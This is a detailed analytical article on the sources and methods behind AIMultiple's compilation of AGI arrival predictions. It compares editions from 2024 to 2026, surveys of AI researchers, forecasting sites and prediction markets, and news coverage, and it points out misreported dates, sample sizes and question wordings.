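# The sources and methods of AIMultiple's AGI timeline compilation

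## What the compilation is and what it has said since 2017

AIMultiple is a technology research firm that publishes articles and benchmarks for companies choosing software and AI systems. Since mid-2017 it has kept a web page of predictions about the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches human cognitive abilities across all tasks. The predictions come from surveys of AI researchers, from forecasting websites and from public statements by well-known people in the field. Cem Dilmegani, the firm's principal analyst since 2017, leads the work. He trained as a computer engineer, holds an MBA, and spent more than a decade advising companies on technology at McKinsey & Company and Altman Solon. Recent editions also credit Sıla Ermut, an industry analyst with a master's degree in social psychology.

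AIMultiple rewrites the page instead of issuing separate reports, so its contents depend on the date of the visit. Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity*, in the edition of 9 November 2026, claims a total of 10,000 predictions and expects AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. In the spring of 2024, the page's answer was "before the end of the century". Some of that change reflects a real shift in forecasters' views, and some comes from changes in what AIMultiple includes and how it words the answer at the top of the page.

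### The terms

In most usage the singularity is distinct from AGI and means a hypothetical runaway rise in machine intelligence, in which AI systems improve themselves faster than people can follow. AGI might set it off, precede it by decades, or never lead to it. The compilation often treats the two as one. In its April 2024 edition, AIMultiple's *When will singularity happen?* used AGI as another name for the singularity. By November 2026 Dilmegani had defined the singularity more fully, as an event that brings a rapid increase in machine intelligence, but in the questions and answers at the end of the page he still gives AGI and superintelligence as the more common names for that event. Two answers later, he places superintelligence at a stage beyond AGI. A reader asked in January 2024 whether AIMultiple was calling the arrival of AGI the singularity, and the comment still has no reply.

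The difference can move a date by decades. The compilation includes a 2012–2013 survey in which the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about both steps. Dilmegani reports that respondents saw a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow AGI within two years and a 75% chance that it would follow within 30. In an interview for Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, criticized public talk about the singularity in general, describing the mixing of the two ideas as deliberate.

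Several research teams instead asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which each team defined in its own way, usually by the jobs or tasks that machines could take over. Other teams described a threshold without using that term. Baobao Zhang, for example, asked 296 experts when machines would surpass the median human worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks. Ross Gruetzemacher asked 165 experts about 99% of the tasks for which people are paid. AIMultiple records all of these results as dates for AGI.

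A survey of this kind usually yields a median forecast, the year for which half of the respondents gave an earlier answer and half a later one. The respondents are often a much smaller group than the invitees, the people who were sent the questionnaire. If people who expect AGI soon are also more willing to answer, the median will be earlier than it would have been had every invitee answered.

Forecasting websites are open to anyone, whether or not they know much about AI. On Metaculus, users enter estimates, and the site combines them into a community forecast. On a prediction market such as Kalshi, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays one dollar and trades at 45 cents implies a chance of roughly 45%, which is the figure Dilmegani gives for OpenAI reaching AGI by 2030. He also counts Metaculus as a prediction market, although its users do not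 trade.

### Four editions compared

Bardia Eshghi, replying to a reader for AIMultiple in 2023, said that the article was first published in mid-2017 and had been constantly updated since. In January 2021 a reader commenting under the page mocked people who expected AGI in 2060, and Dilmegani answered that he would be quite happy to live to see that year. The 2060 date fits the April 2024 edition, in which AIMultiple said the consensus in the 2010s was that AGI was around 50 years away.

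The titles have changed along with the totals. The 2024 title referred to "1700 expert opinions" (the page gives only the year, but the saved copy is from April). In May 2025, Dilmegani's *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?* instead cited 8,590 "predictions", a word that also covers forecasts by users of a public forecasting site.

| Edition | Predictions claimed | Source groups | Headline answer |
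|---|---|---|---|
| AIMultiple, April 2024 | 1,700 | Five surveys; a few named people | Before the end of the century |
| Dilmegani, May 2025 | 8,590 | Ten surveys; Metaculus; 12 named people | Researchers around 2040; entrepreneurs around 2030 |
| AIMultiple, February 2026 | 9,800 | Surveys; forecasting communities; entrepreneurs | Researchers in the 2040s; communities around the 2030s; entrepreneurs within a few years |
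| Dilmegani, November 2026 | 10,000 | 11 surveys; forecasting sites; 18 named people | Late 2020s to early 2030s |

The total grew fivefold between the first two of these editions, but most of the added material was not new. Zhang's survey dates from 2019 and Gruetzemacher's from 2018. The largest addition was an October 2023 survey with 2,778 respondents, run by AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about the future of the field. Dilmegani dated the four Metaculus questions to 2020 and 2022. The new material was some statements by individuals and a 2025 survey of 475 people for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which respondents were not asked for a date. So AIMultiple's headline answer moved from "before the end of the century" to "around 2040" largely because it added evidence that already existed when it published the earlier one.

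The April 2024 answer also summarized its sources loosely. AIMultiple wrote that in all five surveys the majority of participants expected the singularity before 2060. In one of the five, a 2019 survey of 32 experts, only 45% expected it by then, while 34% chose a later date and 21% said it would never happen.

Unlike the earlier changes, the one in November 2026 removed the distinction between researchers and entrepreneurs. In 2025 and in February 2026, the top of the page kept the two groups apart, and readers could see that they disagreed. Dilmegani now gives one range for everybody, ending in the early 2030s. Further down the page, he writes that most surveys of researchers put a 50% probability on AGI between 2047 and 2061. The newest survey he includes is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose experts answered in April and May 2026. Their median forecast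 for when half of the panel will agree that AGI exists is 2050, assuming it occurs at all. The range at the top therefore cannot be a summary of the surveys, but it matches the forecasts of the company heads and some of the forecasting sites.

Between May 2025 and November 2026, the start of the page's survey range moved from 2040 to 2047, mainly because AIMultiple corrected a date it had misreported from the 2023 survey. The page's headline answer moved earlier over the same period.

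Giving old surveys little weight would support a single early range. Many of the surveys predate ChatGPT, one dates from 2009, and forecasting sites can be updated within hours of news. But the 2026 panel is recent, and its median is still 2050. Dilmegani also gives a reason for caution about the entrepreneurs when he calls their optimism unsurprising because they benefit from increased interest in AI, and he does not explain why the headline should reflect their predictions.

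The compilation's answer to whether AGI will ever happen has changed less. In the April 2024 edition it was "according to most AI experts, yes", and since 2025 it has been that most experts think AGI is inevitable. Dilmegani supports this with an argument instead of a survey result. The argument is that human intelligence is fixed while machine intelligence is growing, so machines will overtake people unless they run into some hard limit, which nobody has yet found. That is a reason to expect AGI eventually, but it doesn't show how many experts accept the reasoning or would go as far as calling AGI "inevitable".

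### The chart, the changelog and the data file

The main chart in the November 2026 edition plots the year people made a prediction against the year they expected AGI. Its three groups are scientific predictions from surveys, individual predictions from named people, and predictions from Manifold, Kalshi and Metaculus, with about 3,900 predictions between them. For each year, Dilmegani plots one weighted average per group.

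The groups' names do not fully match their contents. The list of individuals includes the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, the academic researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber and the investor Masayoshi Son, so it does not represent the views of either entrepreneurs or scientists as a group. The prose also covers Polymarket, another prediction market, and Samotsvety, a small team of experienced forecasters, but neither is among the three sites that Dilmegani names for the chart. The source counts are also inconsistent. He gives 11 surveys near the top but 10 peer-reviewed papers in the note on methods, and he refers to 18 individuals, but the list has 14.

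The chart can easily mislead, as an exchange in the comments shows. In May 2026 a reader named Ellis asked why scientists had become more pessimistic, since their expected year was 2045 for predictions made in 2012 but 2068 for those made in 2018. Ermut replied in September that researchers had probably seen several more years of progress and realized how hard general intelligence is. A simpler explanation is that the two points match different surveys, Müller and Bostrom's, whose result the compilation gives as 2040 to 2050, and Gruetzemacher's, which had a median of 2068. Gruetzemacher asked different people and set a very demanding threshold, 99% of all paid tasks. The gap between the two surveys may therefore be weak evidence that anyone changed their mind.

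The page's changelog counts 32 updates and is useful for seeing which parts AIMultiple has changed. Its entries record, for instance, that the firm added a section on the chart's methods, and that it added predictions by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind. The changelog is much less useful for tracing the numbers. One entry notes an update to the number of predictions in the introduction but gives neither the old number nor the new one.

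AIMultiple offers a download of 274 data points with their dates, in four spreadsheets and a file of explanations, and reserves more detailed data for Premium members. Saved copies of the page do not include the download, and the page's text does not list the 274 points, so an outside check has to start from the prose and the original surveys. If 274 points stand for 10,000 predictions, many of them must be results for a whole survey or forecasting question rather than one person's view.

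### How news outlets presented the 2025 edition

AIMultiple updated the page on 18 February 2025, and that version reached a wide audience. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* presented it as a new analysis of about 8,600 expert predictions and said it had cut 20 years from earlier estimates. The 20 years is the difference between two round numbers in AIMultiple's summary, which said researchers had predicted AGI around 2060 a few years before and now predicted it around 2040. Using the 2023 survey's actual date of 2047 reduces the cut to about 13 years. The shift is still real, because AI Impacts had asked nearly identical questions in 2022 and got 2059. The year 2026 in the headline comes from individuals such as Amodei, not from these surveys.

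Live Science also changed the meaning of two results. It reported that averaging the data gave a 50% probability of AGI between 2040 and 2061. In AIMultiple's text, different surveys gave a 50% chance of AGI by dates ranging from 2040 to 2061, which does not mean a 50% chance that AGI will arrive within that range. The article also gave 2040 as the latest date suggested by the 2023 survey, whereas the compilation presented it as an estimate that could prove too early or too late.

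Darren Orf's Popular Mechanics article about the compilation circulated under more than one headline. The blog intuitivefred888 (2025) reposted it in September 2025 as *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 6 Months, Scientists Suggest*. By 3 October a web index had recorded a Popular Mechanics article that opens with the same text but is titled *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 3 Months, Scientists Suggest*. No survey in the compilation supports either headline. The article's only basis for a span of months is the view of Anthropic's chief executive. Dilmegani had listed him, in a section on entrepreneurs and individual researchers, as expecting the singularity by 2026.

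The body of the article, as reprinted on mediastreet.ie, is more careful than its headlines. It quotes AIMultiple's separate dates for researchers and entrepreneurs, and notes that some experts expect AGI never to arrive. But it also calls the compilation a "survey" with "respondents", as though AIMultiple had asked one group of people the same questions.

ZME Science described the 8,590 predictions as 8,590 scientists, entrepreneurs and AI researchers. More than 3,290 of the predictions came from participants on Metaculus, where one person can answer several questions. The article appears to date from 2025, because it places a 2024 book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil in the previous year. It also claims that many researchers a decade earlier believed AGI was a century away. The compilation contradicts this, since Müller and Bostrom's respondents in 2012 and 2013 gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving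 by a date between 2040 and 2050.

The 2025 figures were still being cited after AIMultiple updated its page. In an article written after 30 July 2026, Live Science cited "a 2025 study" of over 8,000 predictions by AI experts, entrepreneurs and scientists for a roughly 50% chance of AGI within a few decades. The description fits AIMultiple's page, where the company had claimed 9,800 predictions since at least February.

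## Surveys of AI researchers and how the compilation reports them

The November 2026 edition lists nine surveys that give some indication of when AGI will arrive. For most of them, Dilmegani's date is within a year of the one in the original paper. His descriptions of the respondents and the questions are less reliable, and he leaves out some important results, such as the much later dates that AI Impacts got when it asked about jobs instead of tasks.

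The earliest surveys went to small groups with a strong interest in the subject. In 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for researchers who want to build general intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) summarizes that survey and reports a new one. Later teams mostly wrote to researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS (formerly NIPS). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of this kind from 2016, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the repeats of 2022 and 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey from 2019, while *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice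 and Lee, 2019) reports one that recruited people in person at three conferences.

Of the other two surveys, Emerj's *When Will We Reach the Singularity?* is a web article by a firm that covers AI in business, based on interviews with 32 researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from the eighth wave of LEAP, its standing panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records.

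Most of these teams asked for probabilities instead of a single date. A respondent might name the years by which a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The teams then took the median of the 50% years, or fit a curve to each person's answers and combined the curves.

| Survey | Who was asked | Answers | Milestone | 50% date in the original | Date in the compilation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
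| AGI-09, 2009 | Conference attendees | 21; number of invitees unknown | Passing a Turing test; a third-grade exam; Nobel-level research | 2040; 2030; 2045 | Around 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | Four groups (see below) | 170 of 549 | A machine able to do most human jobs no worse than a typical person | 2040 | 2040–2050 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | NIPS and ICML authors | 352 of 1,634 | "Unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | 2061 | 2060 |
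| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | Attendees of three AI conferences | 164 complete, from 406 invitees | AI can do 99% of the tasks people do for pay, at or above a typical human's level | 2068 | 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 524 of 2,652; 289 used for this date | Machines collectively beat the median paid human at over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 | 2060 |
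| Emerj, 2019 | AI researchers with PhDs | 32 | Computer intelligence exceeds human intelligence, with profound consequences for society | None; 45% chose a date before 2060 | Same |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 (17% of invitees) | As in 2016, but ignoring tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury duty | 2060 | 2059 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 (15%); 1,714 used for this date | As in 2022 | 2047 | 2047 |
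| LEAP Wave 8, 2026 | Standing panel of experts | 205, according to Dilmegani | Most panelists agree that AGI exists (definition below) | 2050, if before 2100 | 2050, if AGI occurs |

The AGI-09 dates come from Müller and Bostrom's summary, and none of them is 2050. Dilmegani's "around 2050" may be a loose reading of all the answers, since the survey also covered a fourth achievement, superhuman intelligence. The survey had 21 respondents, all at a conference devoted to AGI, so they can't represent AI researchers in general.

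### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Müller and Bostrom avoided the terms "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because they worried that familiar terms would put some experts off or associate the questionnaire with one camp. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), a term they treated as new. They invited 549 people and sent up to two reminders.

| Group | Invitees | Respondents | Median 50% date |
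|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 |
| Attendees of two AGI conferences in 2012 | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 |

The AGI conference attendees made up 42% of the respondents and gave the earliest dates, so they strongly influenced the overall median of 2040. Many people in the first two groups also knew who was running the survey, because Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted their conferences. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. To find out whether the survey was missing critics like him, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to answer, but only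 three did, which was too few to tell.

The mean 50% date was 2081, four decades later than the median. The form accepted any year from 2012 to 5000, so a few very late answers could raise the mean a lot while hardly affecting the median. Respondents could also tick "never", and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of both the mean and the median. Seven people ticked it for the 50% date, so counting them as very late answers should move the median only slightly. But 28 people, about a sixth of the sample, ticked it for the 90% date, and Dilmegani reports the 90% date as 2075 without mentioning them. His range of 2040 to 2050 for the 50% date comes from the paper and matches the spread of the four group medians.

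Dilmegani writes that 550 participants answered the question "When is AGI likely to happen?", but only 170 people answered, and they were asked a different question. The first mistake is easy to make because Müller and Bostrom's paper calls its roughly 550 invitees "participants". The second probably came from an Emerj article that compares Emerj's own results with theirs. The article words the question identically, says that the philosophers put it to "the 550 participants", and introduces the two men with nearly the same biographical details, including Bostrom's 200 or more publications. Unlike the compilation, it states that it has paraphrased the questions and replaced HLMI with AGI.

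The claim that AIMultiple borrowed from Emerj is an inference. Dilmegani cites the original paper for this survey, and AIMultiple's page goes back to 2017, so Emerj could have borrowed from AIMultiple instead. But Emerj presents the paraphrase as its own, and Dilmegani cites the same Emerj article for Emerj's survey of 32 researchers. Whatever its source, the error makes the survey look more than three times as large as it was, which matters if AIMultiple weights its averages by number of participants.

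In the April 2024 edition, AIMultiple also misreported probabilities as shares of participants. It wrote that 10% of participants thought AGI was likely by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The median respondent was 90% confident of HLMI by 2075, so about half of those who gave a year, rather than nine in ten, were at least that confident of HLMI by then. By May 2025 Dilmegani had restated the figures as probabilities, but he still gave the number of participants as 550.

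A milder form of the same confusion remains in his account of the 2019 survey. It says that half of the respondents expected the milestone before 2060, but 2060 is the year when a single curve for the whole group passes 50%. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's three answers, took the median of each of the two numbers that define the curves, and used those medians to draw the group's curve.

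### The AI Impacts surveys and the effect of wording

The three AI Impacts surveys are the best evidence on whether researchers' views have changed, because the questions stayed nearly the same. The response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. In 2016 Grace and colleagues compared respondents with a sample of non-respondents and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. In 2023 only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI, so most of the answers came from people who had not studied the question closely. Grace and colleagues take the low figure as a sign that people with an ideological interest in the subject did not dominate the sample.

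AI Impacts set a harder milestone than Müller and Bostrom, since machines must do every task better and more cheaply than people, rather than match a typical person in most professions. Grace and colleagues point out that easier milestones should produce earlier dates, all else being equal, so at least some of the difference between 2040 and 2061 may come from the definition. "Every task" also includes physical work, while the compilation defines AGI by cognitive abilities alone.

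Dilmegani misreported the date from the 2023 survey as 2040 instead of 2047 in the May 2025 and February 2026 editions, and gave no probability with it in the May 2025 edition. The wrong date may have come from one half of the sample. Grace and colleagues gave half of the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. Respondents given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, which is 2040 counting from 2023. Those given fixed years put it 34 years away. The match could be a coincidence, and Dilmegani does not explain his figure.

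His other AI Impacts dates need only small corrections. He dates the first survey to May 2017, when the paper appeared, but respondents answered in May and June 2016. His date of 2059 for the 2022 survey's forecast is hardly an error, because the 2025 paper also gives that survey's forecast as 37 years.

AI Impacts combines the two ways of asking because they are logically equivalent and its researchers had no clear guidance on which is more accurate. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in 2019, when fixed probabilities shortened the timelines by 57%. The surveys by Müller and Bostrom and by Gruetzemacher's team used only fixed probabilities, so their dates are probably earlier than a combined method would have given. The compilation lists all of these results together without mentioning the difference in method.

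Asking about jobs had an even larger effect. AI Impacts asked a separate group of respondents about the full automation of labor, the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 these respondents gave a 50% chance of this by 2116, compared with 2047 for HLMI. The gap was wider in the earlier surveys, at 2164 against 2060 in 2022 and 2136 against 2061 in 2016.

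This is strange, because machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job, or be close to it. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they note two differences in the questionnaires. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. And before answering about all jobs, respondents had to consider four specific occupations and think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a hard case first may have made full automation seem further away.

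Dilmegani mentions none of this, although AI Impacts describes both questions on the page he cites for the 2023 survey. The 69-year gap suggests that the respondents had no settled view of the date, though HLMI is arguably closer to what people mean by AGI, which could justify using it alone. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, recommends combining the two questions. Averaging their curves would put the 50% date between 2047 and 2116.

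### Thresholds in the 2018 and 2019 surveys

In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about several levels of automation, but Dilmegani reports only the date for the highest, 2068 for 99% of tasks. The median answer for 90% of tasks was 25 years, or 2043. This affects the comparison with the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, also in the compilation, which used a threshold of just over 90% and gave a date of 2060. The 2018 group looks eight years more pessimistic than the 2019 group when the 99% figure is used, but it was 17 years more optimistic at the more comparable 90% threshold.

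Dilmegani also slightly misstates the number of respondents. He gives 165 experts, but the paper has 164 complete responses, and the team discarded seven of those because the respondents worked in areas such as sales, human resources or journalism. He also says that 75% of respondents expected the 99% milestone within 100 years, and cites Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023) for the survey instead of the paper. The paper reports probabilities for that period, and the median respondent gave a 90% chance of reaching the milestone within about 100 years.

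The compilation omits a part of the 2019 survey that offers a rare test of whether the same people changed their minds. Zhang and colleagues resurveyed respondents from 2016 and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. Under the 2016 definition, this group's 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that researchers were becoming more optimistic in those years.

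Emerj asked its 32 researchers to choose a period for the singularity, not to give probabilities. Among those who answered, 62% chose a date before 2100, including the 45% who chose one before 2060. If the 21% who thought the singularity unlikely ever to happen are counted as answering after 2100, the median lies between 2060 and 2100. The published percentages do not fit 32 answers, since no whole number of people out of 32 rounds to 45%. They all fit 29, so three researchers may have skipped the question. Dilmegani reports "unlikely to ever occur" as a prediction that the singularity never would.

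### The 2026 panel

LEAP's definition of AGI is the most detailed of the nine. The system must be commercially available and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must be able to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked panelists how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed, and then asked in what year this would happen, assuming it did.

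The median expert gave an 80% probability to the first question. For the second, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Dilmegani says the 2050 date is conditional on AGI occurring, but he leaves out the 80% and the 2100 limit, so readers can't tell how much the condition matters.

If there is an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, the overall chance by any earlier year is 80% of the conditional chance, or 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the probability rises evenly between those years, the overall chance reaches 50% roughly in the late 2050s. This date is approximate because the calculation combines medians that may belong to different people, and because experts who doubt that AGI will arrive this century may also give later dates.

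The size of the panel is uncertain. Dilmegani gives 205 experts and 52 superforecasters, 257 in all, but the Forecasting Research Institute mentions 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both the first wave and this one. The smaller figure may cover only those who answered certain questions.

### Surveys the compilation leaves out

By 2022 Zhang and colleagues knew of 19 surveys on the subject, going back to 1972. The compilation has six from before 2022. The most important omission is probably Toby Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), which used the same definition of HLMI as Müller and Bostrom. Walsh noted that only 29 of their 170 respondents were leading AI experts, and he expected researchers outside the AGI community to be more cautious. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, he got answers from 200 AI researchers, 101 robotics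 experts and 548 readers of an article about a poker-playing program. The readers' median was 2039. The two expert groups had medians of 2061 and 2065, though later papers disagree about which group gave which. As Walsh expected, the experts he chose were more cautious than Müller and Bostrom's, and with the same definition their medians were more than 20 years later.

Müller and Bostrom describe two other surveys that the compilation omits. At AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 123 people voted on the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 41% chose more than 50 years and another 41% chose never. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed 35 people at a conference in 2011, and the median date they gave for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050. The compilation also omits a survey with earlier forecasts, which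 Timelines Wiki lists in its *Timeline of AI timelines*. In that survey, conducted at another AGI conference in 2011, nearly half of the 60 participants expected AGI before 2030.

Dilmegani does not explain how he chose his surveys. His note on methods describes them as 10 peer-reviewed papers, but Emerj's is an article on a company website, and the LEAP results come from a research institute's own online report. The other seven surveys appeared in at most six papers, because the 2022 and 2023 surveys share one. Müller and Bostrom's is a chapter in a book that Müller edited. Unless AIMultiple also used papers that it does not name, the description is wrong for at least four of the 10.

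## Forecasting platforms and statements by named people

Most dates the compilation takes from forecasting sites and named people fall between 2026 and 2035, well before the dates in the recent surveys. But few of these forecasters were predicting AGI as the compilation defines it, and Dilmegani has put some of their forecasts in the wrong year.

### What the forecasting questions ask

The November 2026 edition gives results for seven questions on four sites. The figures are from August 2026, except those for the question about top forecasters, which closed in 2022.

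| Site | What users predict | What settles the question | Result in the compilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | When "weakly general" AI will arrive | One system passes four tests | 2028 (1,800 users) |
| Metaculus | When general AI will arrive | One system passes harder tests, including a robotics task | 2033 (1,900 users) |
| Metaculus | When an AI will pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test | A credible report of a well-designed test | 2029 (180 users) |
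| Metaculus | What date top forecasters would give for AGI on 1 July 2022 | The top forecasters' date | 2035 (81 users) |
| Manifold | When an AI will be able to pass a high-quality, adversarial Turing test | Criteria still in draft | 2034 (over 1,100 users) |
| Kalshi | Whether OpenAI will achieve AGI before 2030 | An announcement by OpenAI | 45% |
| Polymarket | Whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2027 | An announcement by OpenAI | 9% |

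Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, put the "weakly general" question to Metaculus users on 18 January 2020. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the four tests:

- a Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which, at the standard of the silver Loebner Prize for chatbots
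- a score of at least 90% on Winograd questions, which test common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to
- a 75th-percentile score on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages
- exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

Anthony describes all four as easy for a typical college-educated person, so a system could pass them and still fall far short of matching people at every cognitive task. His introduction also cites a survey result of 2040, which matches Müller and Bostrom's. Metaculus users could read that result before making their own forecasts, so the forecasts and surveys are not fully independent evidence.

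The general AI question has much harder criteria. According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, and average at least 90% on a large set of questions from many fields. It must also control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions. The compilation's definition of AGI covers only cognitive abilities, so the robotics test could make this forecast later. Dilmegani gives the titles of the two questions but none of their criteria.

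In an adversarial Turing test, the judges try to unmask the machine and the human participants try to prove that they are human. The AI passes under the Metaculus rule in *Barnettian AGI* if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants, so it has to beat only the least convincing of them. But an AI could still fail for reasons unrelated to intelligence. One Manifold trader argued that nobody would train an AI to lie as much as the test requires. The forecasting team Samotsvety (2023) used a similar test and warned that judges might still be able to unmask an AI long after it had become very capable.

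Manifold's *AGI When?* is meant to find the median prediction, but the year displayed at the top is a mean, in which the site weights each year by its probability. One trader noticed that the site displayed 2031 even though the years up to 2029 had a combined probability of 62%, which puts the median in 2029 or earlier. The 2034 in the compilation is probably later than Manifold's median for the same reason, and it is not directly comparable with the medians from Metaculus.

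The 81 Metaculus users behind the 2035 forecast were guessing what top forecasters would say on 1 July 2022, not when AGI would arrive. Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) gives the outcome as June 2030, so the users' median of May 2035 was about five years too late. Dilmegani included the guess in both the 2025 and 2026 editions without giving the outcome.

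### Markets and company announcements

Metaculus has no trading, although Dilmegani describes it, Manifold and Kalshi as markets where participants trade. The site scores users for accuracy, as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains, but they have no money at stake and cannot profit by correcting a price they think is wrong. The final score on an AGI question may also be decades away. Manifold users trade with play money.

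Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, but their questions are about what OpenAI will announce. Dilmegani reports both prices as the chance that OpenAI "achieves" AGI, although the title of the Polymarket question he cites uses the word "announces". According to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, the Kalshi market resolves to yes if OpenAI announces by 31 December 2029 that it has attained AGI.

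OpenAI could make that announcement under a loose definition of AGI, or it could build AGI without announcing it. It may also have commercial reasons to choose one date over another. Dilmegani notes that AGI would end OpenAI's exclusive partnership with Microsoft. Insiders could know about an announcement in advance, and Drew reported in *When Will We Reach AGI* that companies were trying to stop employees from betting on confidential information. A well-informed price may therefore be better evidence of OpenAI's plans than of its technology.

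Another company might also achieve AGI before OpenAI. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* shows a 71% chance that some company will announce AGI before 2030, while the same app has shown 44% for OpenAI alone. The two prices may come from different days, but the size of the gap suggests that OpenAI's chances are a poor proxy for the industry's. Even the broader question requires a company to say explicitly that it has AGI, not just an "AGI-like" system.

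### Forecasts listed under the wrong year

In the May 2025 edition, Dilmegani wrote that Metaculus users had predicted in 2020 that weakly general AI would arrive in 2026 and general AI in 2030. The questions opened in 2020, but users predicted much later dates that year. The forecast for weakly general AI was 2050 in early 2020, according to The Decoder. The earliest date it reached that year was about 2032. The median forecast for general AI was around 50 years away.

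The number of participants also shows that the date is wrong. Dilmegani reported 1,563 answers to the weakly general question, but only about 20 people had answered it by early 2020, and the total was still 747 when The Decoder wrote about it, soon after GPT-4's release in 2023. He evidently combined forecasts from 2025 with the year the questions opened.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares forecasts from several sources and gives figures for October 2022. These figures, together with saved copies of the Metaculus pages, show how the forecasts changed.

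| When users gave the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | The Decoder |
| 2022, about a year before the article | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
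| March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| August 2026 | 2028 | 2033 | Dilmegani |

Listing the 2025 forecasts under 2020 made it look as if Metaculus users had expected AGI within about a decade all along, and hid a drop of more than 20 years in their forecasts. AIMultiple has since corrected this. The November 2026 edition dates the forecasts to August 2026, and Ermut told a reader in September that the earliest data point from forecasting sites was from 2022.

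Dilmegani writes at the top of the November edition that the AGI timeline shortened after the launch of ChatGPT. This fits the AI Impacts surveys, but it fits the Metaculus forecasts in the table less well. Most of the drop in those forecasts since early 2022 came before ChatGPT's launch at the end of November 2022, and both have moved about two years later since 2023.

Dilmegani presents an old Samotsvety forecast as a new one. He writes that eight of the team's forecasters updated their predictions in January 2026, giving a 10% chance of AGI in 2026, 50% by 2041 and 90% by 2164. The Effective Altruism Forum post he cites, *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Yagudin, Mann and Sempere, 2023), gives exactly these figures, also from eight forecasters, but is dated 23 January 2023, before the release of GPT-4. The wrong date also makes a 10% chance of AGI within about three years look like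 a 10% chance within one.

The figures are means of the forecasters' individual dates. Two forecasters who expected AGI around 2060 and 2050 make the mean 50% date later, at 2041, while the median of the eight is 2038. The 90% date of 2164 excludes two forecasters who gave no year because they thought a catastrophe might prevent AGI and put the chance that it would ever arrive at 80% to 90%.

### What the named people said

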